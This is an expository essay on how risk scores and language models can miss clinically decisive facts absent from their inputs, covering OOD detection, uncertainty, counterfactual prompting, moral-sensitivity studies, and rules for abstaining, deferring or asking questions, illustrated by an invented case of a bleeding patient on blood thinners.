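The criticism of classifiers has held up better than the criticism of density models. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied a network that classifies EEGs (brain-wave recordings) as normal or abnormal. They altered recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as by changing the sampling rate or swapping electrodes. Scores that relied on this classifier, including maximum softmax probability and energy, were mostly close to chance. The Signal in the Noise method, which they helped to devise, scored above 0.9 in 10 of 15 tests, but only 0.60 in the hardest.

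They also measured how detection affected the accuracy of the answers. In the table, the mixed data contain equal numbers of normal recordings and recordings with the wrong sampling rate. Coverage is the share of recordings the system answered.

| Cases withheld | Accuracy, normal data | Accuracy, mixed data | Coverage, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Unusual recordings | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
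| Uncertain predictions | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

Withholding unusual recordings removed nearly all the faulty ones but barely helped with the normal data. Withholding uncertain predictions helped with difficult normal recordings but did little about the faulty ones, so a builder should use both methods when possible. However, every fault in this experiment changed the recorded signal, so the result gives no reason to expect a detector to catch a relevant test result filed separately from the recording.

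*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) replies to Li and colleagues and describes its finding as complementary to theirs. It identifies a benchmark that wrongly labeled one of the training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so faulty tests account for some of the worst results in this field.

Detectors don't catch every unusual input. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on supervised image models, including the very large DINOv3-7B. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of model and detector also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Higher accuracy doesn't always help, since *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that training methods that raised accuracy beyond a baseline level sometimes made detection worse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also cites proofs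 that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general without some assumption about what they look like.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that most of the 40 detection methods it covers did worse when a foreign object in an image looked unlike the region the classifier had learned to use. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, for example, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink on the skin much better than black ink. Detectors of this type may therefore be weakest on omitted facts that have the least in common with the model's existing variables.

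### Same inputs, same score

The dog images differed from the cat images in their pixels, but the woman has the same nine values as thousands of patients who don't take blood thinners. Any score computed from those values alone is therefore the same for all of them, as with the inherited clotting disorder described earlier. This argument is stronger than Li and colleagues' because it applies even to a perfect density model.

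Patients who look alike to the score are common in practice. In a follow-up to the audit of emergency-room decisions, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that 2,893 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding fell into 669 groups with identical values on all nine inputs. Most groups held only a handful of people, too few to show where a doctor's opinion was most useful. When the researchers grouped patients by their total score instead, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would do badly at most values, including those just above and below the usual threshold for admission. (Patients with the same total can differ on individual inputs, so this second comparison shows only that the doctors knew more than the total.)

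An invented example, with a larger effect than the earlier one, shows what the tool gets wrong. Of 1,000 patients with the same nine values, 5% take blood thinners and have a 40% risk of a bad outcome, while the rest have a 2% risk.

| Group | Patients | Bad outcomes | True risk | Tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take blood thinners | 50 | 20 | 40% | 3.9% |
| Do not | 950 | 19 | 2% | 3.9% |
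| Everyone | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated across these 1,000 patients as a whole, but its estimate is too low by a factor of ten for those on blood thinners and about twice as high as it should be for everyone else. Its maximum softmax probability is 96.1% for every patient, so whatever threshold the builder sets for withholding an answer, the tool will answer for all of them or for none.

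More data of the same kind would not help. Data from a million more patients with these nine values would only confirm the 3.9%, and every network in an ensemble would converge on that figure.

### Uncertainty that one question would reduce

The same numbers show how a missing variable looks from inside the model. Let Y be 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and let U record whether the patient takes blood thinners. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so for the tool the variance is 0.039 × 0.961 = 0.0375. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

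Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, U) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, U] | X)

The first part is the average variance within the two groups:

0.05 × (0.40 × 0.60) + 0.95 × (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0306

The second is the variance between the groups' true risks:

0.05 × (0.40 − 0.039)² + 0.95 × (0.02 − 0.039)² = 0.0069

About 18% of what the tool treats as chance comes from not knowing a single variable. That share seems modest because it is averaged over all patients, but for the one in twenty most affected by the omission, the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

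Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and *epistemic*, which comes from lack of knowledge. Many add that more data can reduce only the epistemic part. By that test the whole 0.0375 would count as aleatoric, and a builder might conclude that nothing was left to find out. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, use the same decomposition to show that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on which features someone chose to record. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two overlapping classes separate completely once a second feature is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes a separate category for uncertainty that more data from the same source cannot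 remove but data from a different source can. The blood-thinner case seems to fit this category.

Asking about them can make some predictions less certain. For a patient who says yes, the variance rises from 0.0375 to 0.24, because the outcome is much harder to predict at a 40% risk than at a 3.9% risk. Gruber and colleagues prove that a model missing a variable can understate the uncertainty for some cases in this way, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that an added feature can raise uncertainty for a subgroup while lowering it on average. A builder who judged questions by whether they made the model more confident would count this one as a failure for the patients it was meant to protect.

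This calculation leaves out the disabled son because he does not affect the risk of bleeding. Even the best measure of uncertainty about bleeding would not rise because of him.

### When an omitted feature leaves a trace

The argument from identical inputs holds without exception only when the missing fact is unrelated to the recorded ones, and often they are somewhat related. In the intensive-care tests, detectors that treated patients from a cardiovascular unit as familiar distinguished them from patients in other units with an AUROC of about 0.80, presumably because many of the two groups' measurements differ.

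Blood thinners could also show up indirectly. Warfarin, for example, lengthens the time blood takes to clot, so a model with clotting time among its inputs could flag an abnormal value even if it had no field for medication. The flag would show only that clotting time was abnormal, and someone would still have to work out why.

A weaker trace may do harm. Suppose that 30% of patients with heart failure take blood thinners, and that heart failure does not itself affect the risk. A model trained on outcomes would learn a risk of 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 2% = 13.4% for these patients. Gruber and colleagues describe the general effect, in which a model attributes the influence of a missing feature to the recorded features, to the extent that they are related. The model's predictions improve on average, but a patient with heart failure who takes no blood thinners now gets an estimate of 13.4% instead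 of 2%. A detector may not flag this patient as unusual, since heart failure is common.

A builder who already knows which feature is missing can use the trace more directly. If some past records do state who took blood thinners, a small separate model can learn to estimate from the recorded inputs how likely a patient is to take them. The tool can then ask about blood thinners whenever the estimate is high. This avoids the main difficulty that Li and colleagues identify, because the model learns from examples of what it has to find. The resulting flag also names the missing feature. This method cannot catch omissions that nobody has thought of, or cases like the woman's, where the other values give no hint.

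### A second channel

Her case needs information from outside the nine inputs. It might come from a sentence in the notes, her answer to a question, or a doctor who has spoken to her. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove how much such a channel can add. They consider a set of cases that no model of a given class can usefully tell apart. If Ŷ is an expert's judgement about each case, a simple regression on Ŷ within that set has a lower squared error than any of those models, by at least

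4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

apart from a small allowance for cases the models can still partly separate. The covariance is zero if the expert's judgement is unrelated to the outcome, and then the method ignores it.

For the 1,000 patients, Ŷ could be the answer to "Do you take blood thinners?", coded as 1 or 0. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.018, so the theorem guarantees a reduction in squared error of at least 0.0013. The actual reduction is 0.0069, which is all of the variance between the groups. The paper extends the result to free text such as clinical notes. It also tests the idea on recognising a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The algorithms generally matched or beat the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgement could improve the prediction for an identifiable group of nearly 30% of patients.

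A question about who is waiting at home would not reduce squared error, so a builder who chooses questions by their effect on accuracy will drop it. It still has to be on the list because the answer can change what the doctor should do.

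## Recognising an omitted feature in the description of a case

A risk score receives nine values, but a language model can also read the nurse's note. Suppose the note on the woman who vomited blood gives her test results and says that she takes a blood thinner, that she is wearing a dark red coat, and that she can't stay overnight because her disabled son is at home and nobody else looks after him. A detector that receives only the nine inputs can't pick up these last three details. The language model has them in its prompt, but it still has to work out which ones are relevant to the advice.

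Doctors have the same difficulty. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* discusses *contextual errors*, which clinicians make when they overlook a patient's circumstances. In its example, a patient's blood sugar is rising because their caregiver has fallen ill. A doctor who knows diabetes well could still miss this, because applying social facts to an individual patient is a different skill from classifying the disease.

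### A list-and-compare procedure

A builder can have the model go through four steps before it gives advice.

1. List the facts in the description, before working out the score or any other standard answer.
2. Mark the facts that have no place in the schema.
3. For each marked fact, change it while keeping the rest of the case the same, and ask whether the advice should change too.
4. Flag the facts that would change the advice, and drop the rest.

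For the woman, the work might look like this:

| Fact in the note | In the score? | Changed to | Effect on the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin slightly low | Yes | | | Leave to the score |
| Takes a blood thinner | No | Takes none | Sending her home becomes reasonable | Flag |
| Disabled son at home, no other carer | No | Son is staying with relatives | Nobody has to arrange care for him tonight | Flag |
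| Dark red coat | No | Blue coat | None | Drop |

The comparison must cover all of the advice, because a model that compares only "admit" with "discharge" may choose to admit the woman either way and disregard her son. Replacing a fact is also better than deleting it. If the note omits her medicines, the model has to guess whether she takes a blood thinner, and the comparison will depend on that guess.

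The doctor then gets a usable warning that the score, which supports discharge, doesn't account for the patient's blood thinner or her son, who can't be left alone tonight.

The list should include what the patient says, even when its importance isn't obvious. In the interview study *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists described 25 cases in which they had fitted care to a patient's circumstances. In 96% of these cases a clue had alerted them, most often a remark, and the most common kind of remark was resistance to a proposed treatment. The specialists chose which cases to describe, so the percentages may not hold more widely. Still, "she says she can't stay" probably belongs on the list even if the nurse didn't write down why. In 12% of the cases the clue was non-verbal, and someone writing a note could easily leave it out.

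Listing comes first because a score of 1 already suggests an answer, and a model that starts from an answer may mention only the facts that fit it. Some evidence suggests that asking for a list also brings out more of the relevant points. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should make. On 100 dilemmas, ordinary answers from three large models earned 68–72% of the marks. When the same models wrote their own checklists, they covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. For four much smaller models, the figures were 54–58% for ordinary answers and 81–86% for checklists.

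Part of that gap may come from easier marking. An automated judge checked whether a model's checklist expressed the same underlying idea as the philosophers' checklist, but it held ordinary answers to the philosophers' exact wording. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, about the same as the checklists' score. So the models may already have been making most of the points in their ordinary answers. A doctor can also check a list, which is at least as good a reason for listing first as the gap in scores.

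### Testing whether a fact changes the advice

The third step is easy to get wrong. A model that habitually ignores carers' duties will give the same advice whether the son is at home or with relatives, so a builder who looked only at that advice would wrongly conclude that the son was irrelevant.

The model therefore needs to make two comparisons. For one, it answers both versions of the case in the ordinary way, in separate conversations. For the other, it sees the two versions side by side and has to say whether a good adviser would treat them differently, and why. An omitted feature shows up as a disagreement between the two:

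| | Usual advice changes | Usual advice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, the difference matters | The model already weighs the fact | Omitted feature: flag it |
| Side by side, the difference doesn't matter | The fact is swaying the model wrongly | Drop the fact |

The ordinary comparison is needed when the schema is implicit, but not with a printed score, because a fact that has no field can't change the score.

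Asking the model how its advice would have changed would be easier, but models are poor at predicting this. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined models' accounts of which changes to a case would have altered their answers. The models easily produced changes that altered their answers but were trivial, and there was a trade-off between making a change small and making it work. They didn't try to predict their own answers without being told to, and telling them to didn't help significantly.

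The side-by-side comparison has some indirect support. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites a 2023 experiment in which prompting a model to reason through counterfactual versions of moral scenarios raised its accuracy by 9–16%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 4%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are probably out of date.

How far does a single added fact move a model's ordinary answer? Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this with a dataset they call Contextual MoralChoice. Each of its 302 dilemmas offers a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variants of each dilemma: one spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims'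 suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family". They then calculated

shift = p(break the rule | variant) − p(break the rule | original)

for 22 models, asking each question 60 times with varied wording and order. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones.

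Shifts of this size are hard to see in one case. Suppose a model recommends admission in 20% of runs when the son is with relatives and in 30% when he is at home. Its most common answer is the same in both versions, so running each once would usually show no difference. With 60 runs of each, the difference is still only about 1.3 times its standard error, and it takes about 150 runs of each to reach twice the standard error. A builder can do that many runs when auditing a model but probably not for every patient, which is another reason to include the side-by-side comparison.

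The models also differed from people in which changes affected them most. On average, spelling out the benefits moved the models most and closeness moved them least. Among 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed, with shifts of 12.2 points for closeness, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that responded most to closeness and suffering, but across the 20 dilemmas its shifts for closeness correlated at only 0.09 with people's, so it tended to respond to closeness in different dilemmas than they did. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank models by, but they are enough to show that a model's agreement with people on the original cases does little to predict how it will respond when a relationship changes.

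A shift doesn't prove that a fact is relevant, either. The vivid variants mostly dwelt on suffering that the original dilemma already implied. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that unrelated unpleasant stories could also sway models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that induced emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements, with less effect on more capable models. The changed version of a case should therefore alter the fact but keep the tone. "Her son is staying with relatives" is a fair replacement for "her son is at home and can't be left alone", but not for a paragraph about how frightened he will be.

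### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

All of this depends on the model putting the right facts on the list. Most tests of moral reasoning make that easy. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writers of these tests keep only the details that plainly matter, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect the details in a short story to be there for a reason. A doctor's summary can have the same effect, so a model that receives the summary instead of the raw notes may do well only because the doctor has already picked out the relevant facts.

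Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities and tested each one. Models and people read a short story and had to

- name up to five morally relevant features,
- divide 100 points of importance among them,
- give a reason why each one matters,
- recommend an action, and
- say what further information might be relevant.

The first experiment used 12 published stories. Six models answered them, as did 22 members of the public, who took three stories each. A separate group of 590 people, the assessors, did all the judging. They compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each of the five abilities. The second experiment used 12 new stories that could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers removed morally loaded language from the stories, added irrelevant details, and included answers from professional philosophers. This time there were 586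 assessors.

One of the new stories closely matches the problem of the omitted feature. A volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family to check whether their home suits a cat. The day is warm, a train passes, and the three children, who are thin and have holes in their clothes, try to hug him. He reports that the home won't do for a cat and mentions what he saw, and his boss tells him to keep it to himself. Any form the rescue uses would presumably be about cats, but the important facts concern the children, and a word like "neglect" never appears in the story.

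The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength β and sets the chance that A beats B at

1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A))

They set the public's strength to 0, so a positive β means that assessors tended to prefer the model's answer. The table gives the results for naming the relevant features, with β converted into the chance that the model's answer beats the public's.

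| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

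On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any measure. Three models were better at weighing the features and four at naming further information, while only GPT-4o was better at giving reasons and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion. On the new stories, Claude (−0.34) and Gemini (−0.17) were worse than the public at weighing features, and no model differed significantly in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini was still better than the public at naming further information, which shows that a model can be relatively good at identifying missing facts while being relatively bad at using the ones it has.

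The reversal looks less dramatic in percentages than in the headline, since even in the worst result assessors preferred the model's answer about four times in ten. The public's answers were also better than typical ones. For each published story, the researchers collected four to six answers and kept the best, preferring those with substantive features and persuasive reasons. They selected the public's answers to the new stories in much the same way, but used each model's first attempt.

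A more basic weakness is that nobody had a list of the features a good answer should contain. The assessors were lay people choosing the answer they thought better, and the researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced them. An assessor who didn't notice the state of the children would give no credit to an answer that mentioned it. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any of the five abilities. Training in ethics may not help with such stories, or lay assessors may be unable to tell when it has helped.

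The cause of the drop between the experiments is also unclear. The new stories had more irrelevant details, but they were also unfamiliar and more plainly worded, and the assessors and human answers were new. Showing the same stories with and without the irrelevant details would have isolated their effect.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues later did roughly that in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), using 1,000 generated cases and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Adding irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar. The clean and cluttered lists scored 0.80 to 0.86 for similarity, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. This is much more encouraging than the 2025 result, although the test has no human comparison and a model that gave the same generic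 list every time would pass. The test could also miss the loss of one crucial fact, because the score is an average over the features on a list. If nine features out of ten matched at 0.86 and the tenth, perhaps the woman's son, matched no better than an unrelated feature, at 0.61, the average would fall only to about 0.84.

### Questions whose answers would change the verdict

Sometimes the description omits the deciding fact. The model can still use the change-one-fact test by applying it to the possible answers to a question. "Does anyone at home depend on you?" is worth considering because "no" and "yes, and he can't be left alone" lead to different plans, whereas every answer to "What colour is your coat?" leads to the same plan.

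*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang et al., 2022) turns this idea into a training method. It builds on Delphi, a model that labels everyday actions as bad, OK or good. Delphi gives a favourable label to offering someone a cup of coffee, but the label should depend on whether that person is a colleague or a toddler. *ClarifyDelphi* trains a model to generate the question that would reveal this. During training, each question goes through the following steps.

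1. ClarifyDelphi reads a situation and writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict ("a colleague") and one that should weaken it ("a toddler").
3. Another model merges each answer with the situation, to give "offering coffee to a colleague" and "offering coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi assigns probabilities to bad, OK and good for each version.
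5. The question earns a reward equal to the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Delphi gives the toddler version probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for bad, OK and good, and the colleague version 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The question then scores 0.45. "When did you offer it?" might produce 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for one answer and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the other, which scores only about 0.015. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to ask questions like the first.

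To test the questions, the researchers asked people whether they could think of one answer that would support their own verdict on the situation and another that would weaken it. They could for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34% for the same question generator without the reward. Simply asking "why" scored 37%, which suggests that bare descriptions often omit motives.

A situation rarely has a single right question. The researchers collected questions from five people for each of 6,425 situations, and two people wrote exactly the same question in only about 10% of them. For a situation about tipping, three of the five asked in different words about the quality of the service, while another asked whether the person could afford to tip.

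The method depends on the quality of the model that supplies the verdicts. One rival system wrote a range of questions for each situation and chose the one that moved Delphi's probabilities furthest. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of answers on both sides for only 35% of its questions. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not always reliable. In the woman's case, if the judging model gave the same advice with or without a dependent son, a question about him would earn no reward, and training would teach the questioning model not to ask it.

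### If any fact may matter

The procedure dropped the coat, but the coat could matter in another case. If a doctor were using the stains on the woman's clothes to judge how much blood she had lost, a dark red coat would hide some of them. With enough ingenuity, someone could invent such a case for almost any detail. If every fact matters in some case, no list of relevant features can be complete.

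In ethics, the view behind this objection is moral particularism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists hold that whether an action is right depends on the particular combination of features in its context, not on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes two degrees of the view. W. D. Ross accepted principles about what counts for or against an action, such as that a promise gives a reason to keep it, but doubted that any exceptionless principle could settle what to do overall. Some later particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, doubt even the principles about what counts for or against an action. In one of Dancy's examples, pleasure is normally a reason to do something, but when a boy enjoys squashing worms, his pleasure is a reason against doing it.

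The woman's son is a bit like that, since he is a reason to send her home and also a reason to keep her in, because she might collapse at home. A checklist that counted a dependant at home as favouring discharge would get some of these cases backwards. Dancy's critics reply that some facts always count the same way, such as that an action would make an animal suffer. They may be right, but a few such reasons would still leave most of the list missing.

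Artificial intelligence has its own version of this difficulty, called the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) explains that AI researchers originally wanted to describe in logic what an action changes without listing the countless things it leaves alone. A later version of the entry considers that technical problem more or less solved. Philosophers took from it a broader question about how anyone can consider only what is relevant without first checking everything else. That question applies directly to a model with a long medical record in its prompt.

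One reply is that an adviser only needs to notice candidate features in the case at hand and test them, so it doesn't need a complete list. If a note contains 20 facts with no place in the schema, the model can make 20 comparisons, even if nobody thought of blood-stained coats beforehand. Dancy makes a similar point about people. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles* contrasts an agent who is predictable because he accepts a set of principles with one who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each situation.

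Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, designed a moral assistant on broadly these lines. Instead of following fixed rules such as "do not lie", it starts from abstract values such as fairness or loyalty and works out what each one requires in the situation. When they tested openly available models against this design, they found persistent weaknesses, above all in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation of the facts rather than deducing what follows from a rule. Reliability case by case is therefore a demanding standard, and builders can't assume that a model meets it.

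The reply works well for the coat and the blood thinner, where a single stated fact either matters or doesn't, but less well for the cat rescue. If the children's shirts were new, the children would still be thin, and if the children were well fed, their clothes would still have holes. Changing one clue at a time may never change the advice, because the other clues still point to neglect. The model has to infer first that the children may be neglected, then add that to its list as a fact to test. A model that doesn't make this inference will test each clue separately and discard them all.

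Facts can also stand in for each other. Suppose the woman has both a neighbour and a sister who could sit with her son. The plan still works if either one is removed, so the test marks both as irrelevant, although she needs at least one of them. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge the same gap in their own experiment, which changed one factor at a time and so could not show how factors combine. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since 20 facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A model could test only the combinations that seem connected, such as everyone who might look after the son, but the test would then depend on the model's own judgement of relevance again.

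More comparisons can't fix the most serious failure, because the same model lists the facts and decides whether each difference matters. If it has learned to treat a carer's duties as medically irrelevant, it may leave the son off the list, or list him and then judge that he makes no difference. Either way, it won't produce a flag. A different model might not make the same mistake, though one trained on similar text may well do so. A person can catch the second mistake if the model shows the facts it dropped as well as the ones it flagged. For this woman, the list of dropped facts would be short, and a doctor who saw "son at home, no other carer" next to "dark red coat" could put it back. Few doctors would read the list for a record of several hundred pages, so the builder would need to have people check a sample of the dropped facts, preferably including some who have been carers.

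## Deciding whether to answer, ask or refer

Once a model finds a possible gap in its schema, it can answer anyway, ask a question or pass the case to someone else. The oldest way to choose is to compare the model's confidence with a threshold. With that method, the model confidently recommends sending home the woman who vomited blood.

### Confidence thresholds

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to answer. In the version that *Odds Law* (2026) gives, a wrong answer costs c_err and abstaining costs c_abs. If a right answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of P(wrong) × c_err, so the system should answer only if

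P(wrong) < c_abs / c_err

Suppose a missed bleed does 100 units of harm and referring the case to a specialist does 5. The system should then answer whenever its chance of error is below 5%. In the earlier invented example, the tool estimates a 3.9% risk of a bad outcome for each of the 1,000 patients with the same nine values. Its estimated probability that the woman is safe to discharge is therefore 96.1%, so it answers. If answering required a probability of at least 97%, it would abstain for all 1,000 patients.

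Researchers usually judge a rule of this kind by its *risk–coverage curve*, which shows how often the system errs at each level of coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities using a function g(x), the chance that the system answers case x at all:

coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[loss × g(X)] / coverage

Risk is the average loss over the cases the system answers. It should fall as coverage falls, but for these 1,000 patients it stays the same. If the tool answered for a random half of them, about 3.9% of those it sent home would still do badly. If it had a record of who took blood thinners, it could answer for only the other 950, at a risk of 2%.

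El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that, under some conditions, a system can make no errors on the cases it answers. The system starts with a finite set of rules, keeps those that fit the training data, and answers only when they all agree. As the data grow, the share of cases it declines to answer shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that the recorded inputs determine the outcome, and an omitted predictor breaks that assumption.

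Geifman and El-Yaniv extended selective classification to deep neural networks in 2017. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes their later SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for rejecting a case. It also describes newer methods that combine selective classification with out-of-distribution detection. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) cites critics who want researchers to judge abstention across many thresholds instead of one. None of these improvements gives the tool a way to rank these patients.

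Chow's rule also gives abstention a fixed price, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out, whereas in practice the price depends on who takes the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace the fixed price with the loss that the next decision-maker would incur, an approach they call *learning to defer*. With s = 1 when the model passes a case on and s = 0 when it answers, training minimises

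Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Suppose a model is poor at recognising skin cancers that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to the doctor, while a model trained to defer would answer them. If the doctor's loss were the same for every case, the two approaches would make the same decisions. Using simulated decision-makers, Madras and colleagues found that deferral could make the whole system more accurate or fairer, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

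Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the deferral rule using only samples of an expert's decisions. More recent work, cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), deals with several experts, gaps in the records of their decisions, and control over each expert's workload.

Learning to defer comes closer to the omitted-feature problem, because Madras and colleagues assume that the person has information the model lacks. But their deferral rule depends only on the model's own inputs. It might learn that doctors do better than the tool with patients like the woman and refer all 1,000 to a doctor, but it could not refer just the 50 who take blood thinners.

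### What a question is worth

Asking a question is an unusual kind of abstention because the tool gets an answer and must then decide again. Chow's rule handles this badly. If the penalty for asking is 0.2% of the penalty for a wrong answer, the rule requires 99.8% confidence before the tool may answer. A patient who takes no blood thinners still has a 2% risk, so after hearing "no" the tool would be 98% sure and would have to ask something else. The rule also gives no reason to ask about her medicines rather than something irrelevant, such as the colour of her coat.

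The alternative is to calculate the value of each question. The illustrative losses are 100 for a missed bleed, 5 for a needless admission and 0.2 for a question. For simplicity, a bleed in hospital adds no further loss.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 0.039 × 100 | 3.9 |
| Admit everyone | 0.961 × 5 | 4.8 |
| Ask about blood thinners and admit those who say yes | 0.05 × 0.60 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.2 | 2.25 |

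Asking first has the lowest expected loss. The whole gain comes from the 50 patients who say yes. Sending one of them home has an expected loss of 40 and admitting one has a loss of 3, so asking reduces the loss by 37 for each of them. One patient in twenty says yes, which makes the average reduction 1.85 per patient asked. The question is therefore worth asking if asking it adds a loss of less than 1.85 per patient.

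Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general rule in terms of benefits. If V(b) is the expected value of the best action given the model's present beliefs b, and b_y are its beliefs after answer y, then a question q is worth

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

and the model should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

A question can improve the risk estimate and still not be worth asking. With these costs, discharge and admission have the same expected cost at a risk of 5/105, or about 4.8%. Suppose half the 1,000 patients have had an ulcer and their risk is 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for the rest. Asking about past ulcers would improve the estimate for everyone, but both risks are below 4.8%, so the tool would send everyone home anyway and the question would waste 0.2. Asking about blood thinners is valuable because learning that a patient takes one changes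 the decision, even though it makes the outcome harder to predict.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people similarly ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if they knew everything. For the bleeding patients, that loss is 3.9 compared with admitting exactly the right people, which would require knowing each outcome in advance. No series of questions about bleeding can be worth more than that, and the question about blood thinners alone is worth almost half as much.

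The patient may also answer wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that store their users' preferences, gives a rule for questions that ask directly for the right decision. The assistant should ask if its chance of error without asking exceeds the chance of a wrong answer plus the burden of the question, measured in errors. The proof requires wrong answers to be equally likely in both directions. That seems doubtful for medicines, since patients presumably forget a drug more often than they invent one, so it is safer to recalculate the full expected loss. If one in ten patients on blood thinners said they weren't taking them, the expected loss from asking first would be about 2.4 instead of 2.25. Asking first would remain the best policy until nearly nine in ten of them answered wrongly.

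Language models can follow the same procedure with estimated probabilities. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model assigns probabilities to the possible situations, then re-estimates them for each possible reply to a question. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Confidence thresholds sometimes came close, but the best threshold depended on the penalty for asking a question. In one set of tests, it was 0.9 when the penalty was low and 0.5 when it was high.

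In the same tests, the method scored −0.96 when the penalty for asking was highest, while a model that never asked anything would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should not score below 0 on average, so the model was probably overestimating the value of the answers. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals. Because the researchers supplied the questions, the results give little idea of whether a model would think to ask about blood thinners.

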